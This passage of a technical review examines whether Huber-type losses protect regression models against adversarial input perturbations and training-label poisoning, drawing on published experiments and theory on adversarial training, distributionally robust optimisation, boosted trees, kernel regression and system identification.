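| Malware | −0.035 | −0.001 | −0.034 | 0.053, 0.043 |
| CBM Compressor | −0.0029 | +0.00001 | −0.0029 | 0.0048, 0.0030 |
| CBM Turbine | +0.0022 | −0.00001 | +0.0022 | 0.0027, 0.0018 |

The clean error hardly changed on any task except Crime, so on the other five almost all of the difference, for better or worse, came from the attack itself. On Boston, for example, the attack raised the error by 29.2 instead of 34.2, about 15% less.

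The rise in squared error under attack depends on the residual r before the attack as well as on the network's sensitivity. Moving a prediction a distance s further from the true value raises the squared error by 2|r|s + s², so a network with smaller residuals has a smaller rise even when its predictions move just as far.

This matters a great deal on Crime. Suppose, for simplicity, that all residuals were the same size and that the attack moved every prediction equally. The undefended network's residual would rise by about 1.9 murders, from √1,840 = 42.9 to √2,010 = 44.8. The Pseudo-Huber network's would rise by about 1.6, from 17.2 to 18.8. Even if it had also risen by 1.9, the rise in squared error would have been about 70 instead of 170, because the residuals were smaller.

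Real residuals on Crime probably vary a lot, so the true shifts could be quite different. If the attack always pushed predictions away from the true value, the published averages are compatible with a typical (root-mean-square) shift of 1.9 to 13.0 for the undefended network and 1.6 to 7.7 for the Pseudo-Huber network. These ranges overlap, so the averages don't establish that the Pseudo-Huber predictions moved less.

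Nguyen and Raff also plotted how the size of the attack's effect was distributed across test points. They found that the Pseudo-Huber loss changed the shape of these distributions relatively little, whereas ANSR moved most points close to zero on every dataset except Malware. However, they define the size of the effect as the distance between the attacked prediction and the true value. If the plots follow that definition, they too combine the model's accuracy with its sensitivity to attack. On CT Slices, images with a true position of about 27 were unusually easy to attack under all the defences.

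### How much could be chance?

Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between retrainings. Combining the two standard deviations and allowing for six retrainings of each network gives an estimate of the standard error of each difference. A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance. The Crime improvement is about 22 standard errors and the Boston improvement about 5. The other four differences, including the two where Pseudo-Huber did worse, are between 0.8 and 1.7. Pseudo-Huber therefore did clearly better on two tasks, and the other four are close to ties.

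ANSR's advantage over Pseudo-Huber is clear by the same test on Boston, Crime and CT Slices, but not on the other three tasks. These calculations account only for randomness in the starting weights. A different split into training and test sets could also change the results, especially on Boston, which has only 506 data points.

The way Nguyen and Raff chose δ may explain some of the ties. About 94% of the values in their range are above 1. On Malware, the undefended network's typical residual was about 0.26 (the square root of its clean MSE), and with any δ above 1, the Pseudo-Huber pull at that residual is within about 3% of the pull of r²/2. On the two CBM tasks, the typical residual was below 0.02, and only about one draw in 1,600 would give a δ that small. By the end of training, then, the "defended" networks on these three tasks were probably minimising almost the same function as the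 undefended ones. (Nguyen and Raff's squared error is twice as large, but their optimiser, Adam, is largely unaffected by a constant factor.)

The paper doesn't report which values of δ the search selected, so it may have selected a very small one. On Crime, by contrast, even the largest δ was well below the undefended network's typical residual of 43, so the loss must have limited the influence of many points. The loss also made by far the largest difference on this task.

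### What Nguyen and Raff concluded

Nguyen and Raff concluded that the robust-regression hypothesis "has merit". They cited Crime, whose label has the widest range of any of their tasks, as apparent confirmation that outliers can make a model much more vulnerable. They also concluded that ANSR does more than act as a robust loss. It beat the Pseudo-Huber loss on every task, narrowly on Crime and Malware but by a wide margin on Boston and CT Slices.

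The second conclusion is better supported than the first. On Crime, ANSR reduced the clean error from 1,840 to 252, a larger reduction than the Pseudo-Huber loss achieved, and it presumably kept squared error as its main loss. So a network could avoid most of the undefended network's error without limiting the influence of outliers. The squared-error networks may have been fitting a few extreme communities too closely, in which case various restraints on the network might have helped. Nguyen and Raff did not test this, for example by removing the extreme communities or training on a transformed label.

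Nguyen and Raff also combined all three defences, using the Pseudo-Huber loss as the main loss and adding both penalties. The combination had a lower attacked error than any single defence on CT Slices (270 against ANSR's 321) and CBM Turbine (0.0119 against 0.0127). On Crime, it did worse than ANSR alone (348 against 287). On Malware, it raised the clean error from 0.067 to 0.181, almost as high as its attacked error of 0.194. They did not report results for the two penalties combined without the Pseudo-Huber loss, so the loss's contribution is unknown.

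### Limits of the experiment

All the networks were small, with a single hidden layer, and Nguyen and Raff tested only one attack radius. A defence that helps at a radius of 0.1 might help less at 0.3. They also did not report how the error under attack varied with δ. This would have been informative because a real effect of the loss should fade as δ grows and the loss approaches squared error.

Some of the networks may also have been poor models. On CT Slices, the undefended network had a clean MSE of 94. *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* uses data from the same source, and its ordinary linear regression reached about 70 (a root mean squared error of 8.34), while its neural network trained with squared error reached about 0.07. These results may not be fully comparable with the 94, because the data contain many images from each of 74 patients, and the task is much easier if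 images of the same patient appear in both the training and the test set. Nguyen and Raff do not describe how they made their split. Still, the gap is so large that their results on this task may not carry over to a well-trained network.

Finally, the attacker could alter any feature freely. About 89% of the entries in the Malware data are zeros, and an input with hundreds of them changed slightly may not correspond to any program that could exist. A more realistic attacker might have been weaker, and the defences could have ranked differently.

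### Later tests

Very few later tests address the question directly. There seems to be no published repeat of the basic comparison, which is to train the same regression network on unattacked inputs, once with squared error and once with a Huber-type loss, and then attack the inputs of both versions. Attacks on regression have received little attention in general. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* called robustness to them "scarcely investigated" in 2024, and a year later *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks* still found practically no publications on the subject.

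The closest test is by Nair, Hochgeschwender and Olivares-Mendez (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation*. They trained networks to estimate the distance to every point in a photograph of a room, using about 27,000 images and adding simulated sensor faults to the training labels. Their proposed loss comes from the Laplace distribution, which gives extreme values a higher probability than the normal distribution does. The network predicts both a value and a scale s, which expresses its uncertainty, and the loss is

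log(2s) + |r|/s

For a given s, the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction has magnitude 1/s for any nonzero residual, so, as with absolute error, it doesn't depend on the residual's size. The main competitor used the corresponding loss for a normal distribution, whose gradient grows with the residual.

The training labels contained many outliers, which should have favoured the robust loss. The Laplace networks did lose the least accuracy when Nair and colleagues replaced clean labels with faulty ones. But when they attacked the trained networks with FGSM, the error grew with the attack radius for every method, including theirs. They claim instead that their method helps detect attacks. The Laplace networks' estimated uncertainty rose as the attack became stronger, which could warn a user not to trust the prediction. Uncertainty also rose in the networks trained with the normal-distribution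 loss, though it varied more when there was no attack.

*Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* measured input gradients instead of running an attack, and it also offers no clear support for losses that limit the influence of large errors. It does not single out absolute error, the extreme case of such a loss, as reducing sensitivity compared with squared error.

Two other studies found that changing the training objective made networks more robust, but neither used a Huber-type loss. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* follows Nguyen and Raff in treating attacks as a symptom of numerical instability. It replaces squared error with a term that encourages similar predictions for similar inputs, and adds a penalty on how much information about the input the network retains. On a dataset of household energy use, its root mean squared error under FGSM was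 0.290, compared with 0.385 to 0.502 for five related methods. Errors on clean data were much closer together, so the advantage was not just better accuracy. The new term compares predictions across inputs, as ANSR does, whereas a Huber loss scores each residual separately. All the competing methods also used some form of information penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new term.

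The other study, *Effective Regularization Through Loss-Function Metalearning* (2020), used an evolutionary search to find new loss functions that improved the accuracy of image classifiers. Networks trained with these losses also resisted FGSM significantly better than networks trained with cross-entropy, at every attack strength tested. Losses that the search selected for performance under attack did better still. This is good evidence that changing the loss alone can help against FGSM. But these losses work by discouraging overconfidence in a class, which has no counterpart in a regression network that outputs a single number.

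Most research on robust losses for regression networks still focuses on bad training data. *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks* (2022) compared the Huber loss with several alternatives on contaminated training sets, but measured the error on clean test data. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) compares a new method with established ones, including the Huber loss, on simulated data.

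Researchers who defend regression models against input attacks have mostly used other methods. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, defended forecasting models with adversarial training and with randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of the input. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) tested adversarial training and purification, which tries to remove the attack from an input before it reaches the model. On a wine-quality dataset, attacks raised an undefended model's root mean squared error from 0.75 to over 15. With the best defence, a form of adversarial training, the error rose only from 0.79 to 0.96. The data and attacks differ from Nguyen and Raff's, but in none of their tests did Pseudo-Huber loss remove nearly as large a share of the error caused by an attack.

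## Robust losses inside adversarial training

Adversarial training, the best defence in the wine-quality tests, changes the inputs that a model learns from. It replaces each training input with the worst one an attacker could have substituted, and keeps the label. Something still has to score the resulting errors, so a defender can combine adversarial training with squared error or with a Huber loss ℓ. The model f then solves a min-max problem:

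minimise over f the average of max ℓ(y − f(x + Δ)), where the maximum is over all changes Δ of size at most ε

Adversarial training of neural networks usually alternates between two steps, as Imaizumi (2023) describes in *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression*. Gradient ascent searches for the change to each input that most increases the loss, and gradient descent then updates the weights on the altered inputs. A linear model needs no search because its worst-case loss has an exact formula.

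### The closed form for a linear model

As Ribeiro and colleagues proved, the worst loss is the loss at a residual of |r| + s, where s = ε‖w‖\* is the largest prediction shift. Squared error therefore becomes

(|r| + s)²/2 = r²/2 + s|r| + s²/2

and the Huber loss becomes

- (|r| + s)²/2 when |r| + s ≤ δ
- δ|r| + δs − δ²/2 when |r| + s > δ

Both formulas penalise large weights, because s grows with the weights. They differ in which training points contribute most to shrinking them. A point's loss increases with s at the rate ψ(|r| + s), which is |r| + s for squared error and at most δ for the Huber loss. With s = 0.3 and δ = 1, the rates are as follows.

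| Residual | Squared error | Huber |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 1 |
| 50 | 50.3 | 1 |

Under squared error, the point with residual 50 creates 63 times as much pressure to shrink the weights as the point with residual 0.5. An outlier therefore distorts an adversarially trained model by pulling the fit towards itself and by increasing the pressure to shrink all the weights. The Huber loss limits both effects, but if |r| + s stays below δ for every point, the Huber and squared-error objectives are identical.

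### A bias that more data do not remove

Some of this shrinking remains no matter how much data the model is trained on. Suppose the true relationship is y = x plus noise, where x and the noise are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1. With unlimited data, ordinary training finds the correct slope of 1 under either loss, while adversarial training with ε = 0.1 gives a slope of about 0.92 under squared error and about 0.90 under the Huber loss with δ = 1. Switching to the Huber loss therefore leaves the bias in place and, in this example, slightly increases it.

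Imaizumi proves that ordinary adversarial training can also fail to converge to the true function when the model is a deep network. This happens because the attack changes the input but not the label, so the network learns to predict the original input's label at the altered input. Imaizumi's correction first smooths the labels, for example by averaging those of neighbouring points, so that the target can change along with the input. With a suitable smoothing method, the largest error anywhere in the input range falls to zero at the best possible rate.

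The theory extends from squared error to general convex losses. Imaizumi recommends these for noise with many extreme values, which is the usual reason for choosing a Huber loss. But a guarantee that the error eventually vanishes does not show which loss gives a lower error under attack on a real dataset.

### The worst distribution within a given distance

Adversarial training lets the attacker move every training point by up to the same radius. Distributionally robust optimisation instead limits how far the data may move as a whole, and minimises the average loss under the worst distribution within that limit. Researchers often measure this movement by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. If this distance is limited to ρ, an adversary can leave most points alone and move a few of them a long way.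 It can also split a training point and move only part of its probability.

In *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017) prove that this complicated problem often reduces to a familiar one. Their theorem requires a linear model, a convex loss with a limited slope (a Lipschitz loss), and inputs and labels that can take any real value. If the adversary cannot change the labels, the worst average Huber loss is exactly

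average Huber loss + ρδ‖w‖\*

The penalty contains δ because δ is the steepest slope of the Huber loss. The Pseudo-Huber loss approaches the same slope, so it has the same penalty. If the adversary can also change labels, the penalty uses the dual norm of (w, −1) instead of w.

The proof shows how to construct the attack. Each of the N training points has probability 1/N. The adversary takes a small fraction γ of one point's probability and moves it a distance of ρN/γ, which uses the whole budget ρ. If γ is tiny, the moved probability lands far out on the linear part of the loss, where each unit of distance adds δ‖w‖\* to the loss. The average loss rises by about (γ/N) × (ρN/γ) × δ‖w‖\* = ρδ‖w‖\*, whichever point the adversary chooses.

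Under squared error, the same move raises the average loss by roughly ρ²N‖w‖\*²/(2γ), which grows without limit as γ shrinks. The worst case is then infinite for any model with nonzero weights, and minimising it makes no sense. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) deals with this by matching the distance to the loss. For squared error, that means a distance of order 2, which averages the squares of the distances moved and so makes long moves much more expensive. The worst average squared error is then finite:

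(R + ρ‖w‖\*)²/2, where R is the square root of the average of r²

Minimising this is the same as minimising R + ρ‖w‖\*. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) gives an objective of this form, the square root of the average loss plus a penalty on the weights.

An adversary who can split training points may seem unrealistic. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also consider one who must move whole points, with an average displacement of at most ρ. This second adversary can never do more damage than the first. The two are equally strong if, for every choice of weights, at least one training point lies on the linear part of the Huber loss, because the second adversary can then use the entire displacement budget on that point. Under the Pseudo-Huber loss, whose slope never reaches δ, the penalty is slightly larger than the damage the second adversary can do.

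### How δ sets the strength of the penalty

The Wasserstein penalty ρδ‖w‖\* can shrink the weights much more than adversarial training does. For example, when a line through the origin is fitted to (−1, −1) and (1, 1) with ε = ρ = 0.1, adversarial training leaves the slope at 1 for every δ, because lowering the slope increases each residual by ten times as much as it reduces the shift. With the Wasserstein penalty, the slope is 1 − 0.1δ up to δ = 10 and zero beyond that, so it is 0.9 at δ = 1 and 0.5 at δ = 5.

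The difference arises because the Wasserstein adversary can concentrate its budget on a few points. Chu proves that, for the same radius, the worst-case loss never rises as the order of the distance increases, so order 1 is the most pessimistic choice. Adversarial training, which limits the perturbation of each point separately, corresponds to infinite order.

Raising δ therefore makes the loss more like squared error, which gives outliers more influence, and also strengthens the penalty on the weights. A researcher who varied δ while holding ρ fixed could easily attribute the effect of one change to the other. This matters less when nearly all residuals are well above δ, because the loss and the penalty are then both roughly proportional to δ.

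### Surrogate losses with a Huber term

In *H-Consistency Guarantees for Regression*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong combine a Huber loss with a direct penalty on the prediction shift. They start from the attacked squared error and bound it by the clean squared error plus a constant ν times the largest shift. The bound relies on labels and predictions staying between −B and B. (The paper puts ν at 3B or more, but the algebra requires 4B in the worst case.) They then replace the clean squared error with another loss L, which gives the objective

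L(r) + τ · max |f(x + Δ) − f(x)|

where τ sets the weight of the shift penalty.

For the Huber loss, the attacked squared error is provably at most the sum of three terms: the lowest achievable clean squared error, C times the excess Huber loss, and ν times the largest shift. C is max(2B/δ, 2)/p, where p is the smallest probability, over all inputs, that a label lies between its expected value and δ below it. A small δ weakens the guarantee by making C large. With B = 1 and δ = 0.2, C is at least 10. The proof assumes that the label noise is symmetric and that the true function is among the models considered. False labels that all err in the same direction would violate the symmetry assumption.

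Mao and colleagues tested linear models on a diabetes dataset and a wheat genetics dataset. They compared three objectives: adversarial training with squared error, squared error plus the shift penalty, and Huber loss (δ = 0.2) plus the shift penalty. They set τ = 1 and used the same radius in training and the attack. The figures are squared errors on test data, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset, radius | Clean: adversarial training | Clean: squared + shift | Clean: Huber + shift | Attacked: adversarial training | Attacked: squared + shift | Attacked: Huber + shift |
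|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, 0.001 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Wheat, 0.005 | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.03 | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.12 |
| Wheat, 0.01 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 0.97 | 1.78 | 1.62 | 1.01 |
| Diabetes, 0.001 | 2.53 | 1.24 | 1.31 | 2.57 | 1.26 | 1.32 |
| Diabetes, 0.005 | 1.12 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1.18 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Diabetes, 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The Huber version had a lower error under attack than the squared version in three of the six settings. On diabetes at radius 0.005, the difference of 0.03 is smaller than the standard deviation of either result, so the only clear improvements are on wheat at the two larger radii. The paper says only that the Huber version "occasionally outperforms" the squared one.

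On the wheat data at 0.01, however, the attack raised the squared version's error by 0.40 and the Huber version's by only 0.04. An attack shifts every prediction of a linear model by the same amount. If the residuals are approximately normal, these increases imply a shift of roughly 0.20 for the squared version and 0.025 for the Huber version, so the Huber model's weights were about an eighth as large in total.

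Such small weights may well be due to a stronger penalty rather than to resistance to outliers. Both versions used τ = 1, but the same penalty counts for more when the main loss is flatter. At a residual of 1, the squared error (r², without the half) has a slope of 2, while the Huber loss with δ = 0.2 has a slope of 0.2. Relative to the main loss at that residual, the shift penalty is therefore ten times as strong in the Huber version. Even at residuals below 0.2, it is twice as strong. For a linear model, the Huber objective is the Wasserstein objective above with ρ = ε/δ, or five times the attack radius.

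A squared-error model with a larger τ might therefore have done just as well. This is consistent with the clean errors on wheat, which fell as the radius grew under both versions, suggesting that these models benefited from more shrinking. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that other values of τ may work better and that cross-validation could select them.

On the diabetes dataset at the smallest radius, the form of the penalty mattered much more than the loss. Switching from adversarial training with squared error to squared error plus a separate shift penalty halved the attacked error, from 2.57 to 1.26. Replacing squared error with the Huber loss while keeping the shift penalty raised it to 1.32. A likely explanation is that adversarial training with squared error puts less pressure on the weights to shrink as the model fits its training points more closely, while the shift penalty keeps its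 full strength.

### Boosted trees

Many regression models for tabular data are ensembles of decision trees. XGBoost, a widely used system, adds trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. A tree repeatedly splits the data by comparing one feature with a threshold, such as a wind speed of 8 metres per second. An attacker who can change that feature by up to ε can move any point within ε of the threshold to the other side.

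To choose a robust split, the training algorithm has to account for where borderline points might end up. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) approximates the worst case by checking only four arrangements: the points stay put, all move left, all move right, or all swap sides. This is fast but may miss the true worst case.

Sharma, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025), in *Learning Robust XGBoost Ensembles for Regression Tasks*, replace the approximation with a constant-time formula for an upper bound on the attacked loss. They tested the method on 19 regression datasets with an attack radius of 0.05. At best, it produced ensembles 44% more robust than the leading earlier method did and 113% more robust than ordinary XGBoost did. These figures compare ways of choosing splits, so they are not evidence for any particular loss.

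The method works with any differentiable loss, including Huber and Pseudo-Huber. Pseudo-Huber is probably easier to use, because XGBoost uses the curvature of the loss to set the size of each correction. The Huber loss has zero curvature beyond δ, so for a group of points with large residuals, only regularisation, if there is any, would scale the correction. The curvature of the Pseudo-Huber loss is always positive, although at a residual of 5δ it is less than 1% of its value at zero.

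### Concave certificates

The exact worst-case loss of a neural network is usually infeasible to compute, so researchers use an upper bound. The standard bound multiplies the attack radius by the maximum slope of the network and the maximum slope of the loss, so it grows linearly with the radius. Chu refines it by tracking how much each layer's output, and then the loss, can change as the input change grows. The resulting bound is a concave curve that flattens out when large changes do proportionally less damage than small ones.

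The refinement does not tighten the bound for the Huber loss. Once a residual exceeds δ, every further unit adds exactly δ to the loss, so the tightest concave curve is the straight line that the standard bound already uses. For the truncated loss with a threshold of 1, the refinement shows that a shift of 0.3 in the prediction can raise the loss by at most 0.255, compared with 0.3 under the standard bound. A network trained with the Huber loss can still get a tighter certificate if its activation functions level off for large inputs, as tanh and sigmoid do.

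These certificates hold for any distribution within the given Wasserstein distance and do not require the loss to be convex or differentiable. They bound the damage an attack could do to a given network, but they do not show which loss produces the safer network. Chu's experiment on Madrid travel times did not test the Huber loss.

### Separating the loss from the perturbed inputs

Measuring the separate effects of the loss and the perturbed inputs would require four models: squared error and Huber loss, each with and without perturbed inputs. Mao and colleagues included a perturbation term in every model, so their tables don't include this comparison. The comparison is easy to make for the earlier example of a line fitted with one false point. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 1, the fitted slopes are as follows.

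| False point | Squared error, ordinary training | Squared error, adversarial training | Huber, ordinary training | Huber, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 11) | 4.33 | 3.75 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The shift an attacker can cause is a tenth of the slope. With the false point at (1, 11), switching to the Huber loss lowers the slope by 2.83, while adversarial training with squared error lowers it by 0.59. Using both gives the smallest slope, 1.28. With the false point at (1, −2), adversarial training removes only a little of the sensitivity that the Huber loss adds.

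In the earlier example with normally distributed noise, changing the loss alone left the slope at 1, while adversarial training lowered it by 8% under squared error and 10% under the Huber loss. So when the training data are clean, nearly all of the protection should come from the perturbed inputs or the penalty used in their place. The Huber loss can contribute a large share when outliers have made the model too steep, but the published experiments do not establish how often that happens in practice.

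## Corrupted training labels, where the bounded pull helps

An attacker who falsifies training labels produces the kind of outlier that the Huber loss was designed to resist. Suppose ten training points lie at (1, 1), and the attacker changes one label to 100. If the model is a line through the origin, f(x) = wx, squared error gives a slope equal to the average label, 10.9. Under the Huber loss with δ = 1, the false point pulls the slope up with force 1, and the nine honest points each pull it down with force w − 1. The forces balance when 9(w − 1) = 1, so the slope is 1.11.

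The cap on ψ works here because the attacker can't change the inputs, so a false label at x can pull on the slope with a force of at most δ|x|. An attacker who could also choose x could make that force as large as they liked. Even with fixed inputs, the attacker can choose which labels to falsify, and those at points with large inputs do the most damage. If the tenth point had been at (5, 5), a false label there would have pulled with force 5 and raised the Huber slope to 1.56.

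The pulls of several false labels add up, as the table shows for ten points at x = 1.

| Labels changed to 100 | Slope, squared error | Slope, Huber (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 20.8 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 40.6 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 50.5 | anything from 2 to 99 |
| 6 | 60.4 | 99.33 |

When m of the ten labels are false and m is below five, the error in the Huber slope is mδ/(10 − m), so halving δ halves the error. With five false labels, the true and false labels pull equally hard over a wide range of slopes, and with six, the fitted slope follows the attacker's labels.

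### Whether the attacker sees the data

How much damage false labels do also depends on what the attacker knows. Norman, Weinberger and Levy (2022), in *Robust Linear Regression for General Feature Distribution*, distinguish two cases. An adaptive adversary sees the training points before choosing the corruptions, and can leave any learning method with an error that does not vanish as the data grow. An oblivious adversary may know the true weights and the distributions of the inputs and the noise, but does not see the individual points. In this second case, the error can shrink to zero even if most labels are false.

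Suppose the inputs are −1 and 1, equally often, and the true slope is 1. An oblivious attacker adds 100 to a random 60% of the labels. The false labels at x = 1 pull the slope up and those at x = −1 pull it down equally hard, so with enough data the Huber slope converges to 1. An adaptive attacker adds 100 to labels at x = 1 and subtracts 100 from labels at x = −1, so every false label pulls the slope up. With δ = 1, the Huber slope is then about 100 if 60% of the labels are false, and 1.11 if 10% are, regardless of the number of points.

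Squared error would also settle at 1 against the oblivious attacker, but it would need roughly 1,600 times as many points to reach the same accuracy, because each false label pulls with a force of about 100 instead of 1. Larger false labels would require even more points.

Norman and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simple training method that takes one point at a time and follows the gradient of the Huber loss. If a share α of the labels is false, the squared distance between the learned and true weights after T points is at most of order

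1/((1 − α)²T)

apart from logarithmic factors. With 90% of the labels false, the method needs about 100 times as many points as with none. The guarantee requires inputs and noise without heavy tails, corruptions that are independent of the inputs, and inputs that vary in every direction. It also requires a δ large enough to keep honest points on the quadratic part of the loss. Several earlier results reached the same rate, but they assumed normally distributed inputs or symmetric corruptions.

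The requirement that inputs vary is essential. In one of Norman and colleagues' examples, the input is always 1 and the true weight is either 1 or −1. The attacker reverses the sign of a random half of the labels, so both weights produce equal numbers of 1s and −1s, and there is no way to tell which is correct. An oblivious attacker can therefore still corrupt the overall level of the predictions, even when the estimated effects of the varying inputs are safe.

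For adaptive attackers, Sasai and Fujisawa (2022), in *Adversarial Robust Weighted Huber Regression*, prove a bound that includes a term proportional to the square root of the corrupted share, which more data do not remove. (Their attacker can alter inputs too, so their method reduces the weight of suspicious inputs before it applies the Huber loss.)

### Attacks concentrated in one region

A linear model uses all the training points for every prediction, so a small share of false labels stays a small share. Methods that predict from nearby points lack this protection. Zhao and Wan (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*, study kernel regression, which predicts the value at x from a weighted average of the labels within a radius h. Their version replaces the average with the value s that minimises

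Σ K((x − Xᵢ)/h) · ℓ(Yᵢ − s)

where K gives each training point its weight and ℓ is the Huber loss. The attacker knows the true function, the data and the method, and can change up to q of the N labels.

Suppose a wind farm has records for 10,000 hours, spread evenly over wind speeds from 0 to 20 metres per second, and h is 0.1. Each prediction then relies on about 100 hours. An attacker falsifies 80 labels, or 0.8% of the total. If the attacker picks them at random, a typical prediction relies on at most one false label. If the attacker picks them all from around 12 metres per second, most of the labels there are false, and the Huber fit follows them.

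Zhao and Wan prove that, with d features, the average squared error under the worst attack is at most of order

δ²(q/N) · min(q/(Nhᵈ), 1) + h² + 1/(Nhᵈ)

The last two terms are the usual errors of kernel regression without an attack, which come from averaging over a region where the function varies and from noise in the labels. The first term is the error the attacker adds. Since Nhᵈ is roughly the number of points within the radius, q false labels in one neighbourhood shift the estimate there by about δq/(Nhᵈ). Squaring this and multiplying by the neighbourhood's share of the input space, about hᵈ, gives δ²q²/(N²hᵈ). Once q exceeds Nhᵈ, the attacker controls a region covering about q/N of the space, and the added error grows in proportion to q.

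A larger radius dilutes a concentrated attack, but it blurs the estimate everywhere, including in regions that the attacker left alone. With a well-chosen radius, the largest error at any input is of order

(q/N)^(1/(d+1)) + N^(−1/(d+2))

and Zhao and Wan prove that no method can do substantially better. The average squared error, however, is larger than necessary when q is large.

Their correction uses nearby estimates. It assumes a limit on the true function's Lipschitz constant and replaces the initial estimate with the closest function within that limit, measured by total absolute difference. If the farm's output appears to jump at 12 metres per second and return to normal at 12.2, the correction removes most of the jump. For any number of false labels, the corrected estimate's average squared error is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

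These results assume that training inputs are reasonably dense everywhere. Where they are sparse, an attacker can form a local majority by corrupting only a few labels. More features make the problem worse. With 1% of the labels false, the attack term in the formula for the largest error is 0.1 with one feature and 0.66 with ten, ignoring constants.

### Learning a system's dynamics under attack

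In system identification, the aim is to learn how a system's state changes from one moment to the next, often from a single recorded run. Kim and Lavaei (2026), in *Huber-based Robust System Identification with Near-Optimal Guarantees Across Independent and Adversarial Regimes*, consider systems of the form

xₜ₊₁ = Aφ(xₜ) + wₜ

where xₜ is the state at step t, φ is a known function, A is the unknown matrix to be learned, and wₜ is a disturbance. Each step provides a training point with input φ(xₜ) and label xₜ₊₁.

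An attack at one step falsifies that step's label. The next step starts from the disturbed state, so its input is correct and only the labels are false. The attacker can still influence later inputs by disturbing the state. Kim and Lavaei limit this influence by assuming that the system is stable and that the disturbances do not have heavy tails.

They prove guarantees for two situations. In the first, every step has random noise and there is no attack. The error of the Huber estimate then falls at the best possible rate, 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. The noise must be independent with mean zero and have some fixed chance of falling within δ/2 of zero. It must also be symmetric unless φ is linear.

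In the other situation, an attack occurs at each step with probability p < 1/2, and there is no disturbance at all between attacks. The attacker knows the whole history and chooses the size and direction of each attack, but not its timing. After enough steps, the error is at most a constant multiple of

δ/(p(1 − 2p))

This bound gets about eight times larger as p rises from 0.4 to 0.49. It also grows as p approaches zero, because in a system without noise only the attacks keep the state moving, and the dynamics are hard to estimate when the state barely moves.

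Absolute error does better than the Huber loss against attacks alone because it recovers A exactly after a finite number of steps, about 100 in an experiment with three state variables and p = 0.4. The Huber estimate with δ = 0.1 kept a small constant error, far below that of squared error. Under noise alone, the Huber estimate improved at the same rate as squared error. The advantage of the Huber loss is that the user does not need to know in advance which kind of disturbance to expect.

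The guarantees do not cover noise and attacks together. In a longer paper, *System Identification under Noise and Attack Regimes* (2026), Kim and Lavaei prove that when both are present, minimising a convex, symmetric loss alone cannot guarantee convergence to the true system for any attack probability above zero. Such losses include squared, absolute, Huber and Pseudo-Huber loss. Their attacker pushes the state in the direction of φ(xₜ), so the false labels all pull A the same way, like those of the adaptive attacker above.

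Without noise, the error of the Huber slope in the example with ten points at x = 1 is δ/9, so lowering δ can make it as small as one likes. Noise in the honest labels prevents this. If there are many points, 10% of the labels are false and very large, and the honest labels have normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1, the slope is too high by about 0.16 under the Huber loss with δ = 1, and by 0.14 even under absolute error. The noise spreads out the honest labels, so the false ones can shift the median.

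Kim and Lavaei's two-stage remedy fits the system with absolute error, discards the steps with large residuals, and refits the remainder with squared error. If the attacks are much larger than the noise, the filter can separate the two and the error again falls as 1/√T. Otherwise, a constant error remains, because the filter keeps some attacked steps and discards some unattacked ones. In their test, attacks of size 20 hit each state variable with probability 0.4, and the noise had standard deviation 1. The two-stage method had a lower error than absolute error alone, which did better than squared error.

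### Deleting points to reverse a conclusion

An attacker might delete training points instead of falsifying their labels. Under squared error, a few points with very large residuals can strongly influence a coefficient, so deleting them can change it a lot. The Huber loss limits the influence of large residuals, so deleting those points has less effect.

Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, measured the difference on data from Progresa, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor households. The data form six sets, covering poor and non-poor households in three periods. For each set, they used a linear regression to estimate how much the programme changed household consumption, then repeatedly deleted the household whose removal brought the estimated effect closest to zero, until the sign changed.

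| Households | Period | Number of households | Deletions needed, squared error | Deletions needed, Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 8 | 10,781 | 224 | 570 |
| Non-poor | 8 | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Poor | 9 | 9,489 | 314 | 817 |
| Non-poor | 9 | 3,769 | 21 | 124 |
| Poor | 10 | 10,368 | 555 | 1,145 |
| Non-poor | 10 | 4,191 | 26 | 162 |

In five of the six sets, the Huber loss raised the number of deletions needed to reverse the estimated effect by a factor of two to six. In the sixth, five deletions were enough under either loss. The effect in that set was not statistically significant to begin with, and under the Huber loss it was only −0.52 pesos, so a few deletions could reverse it.

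The improvement comes from extreme values in the labels. In each set of households deleted under squared error, the highest consumption was between 13 and 33 standard deviations above the mean. Azar and colleagues prove that squared error already withstands the deletion of any small share of the data when the points are independent, the inputs and labels have light tails, and the inputs are not nearly redundant. In their simulations with such data, the damage under the Huber loss grew with the number of deletions in the same way as their bound for squared error. They therefore expect little benefit from the Huber loss when tails are light.

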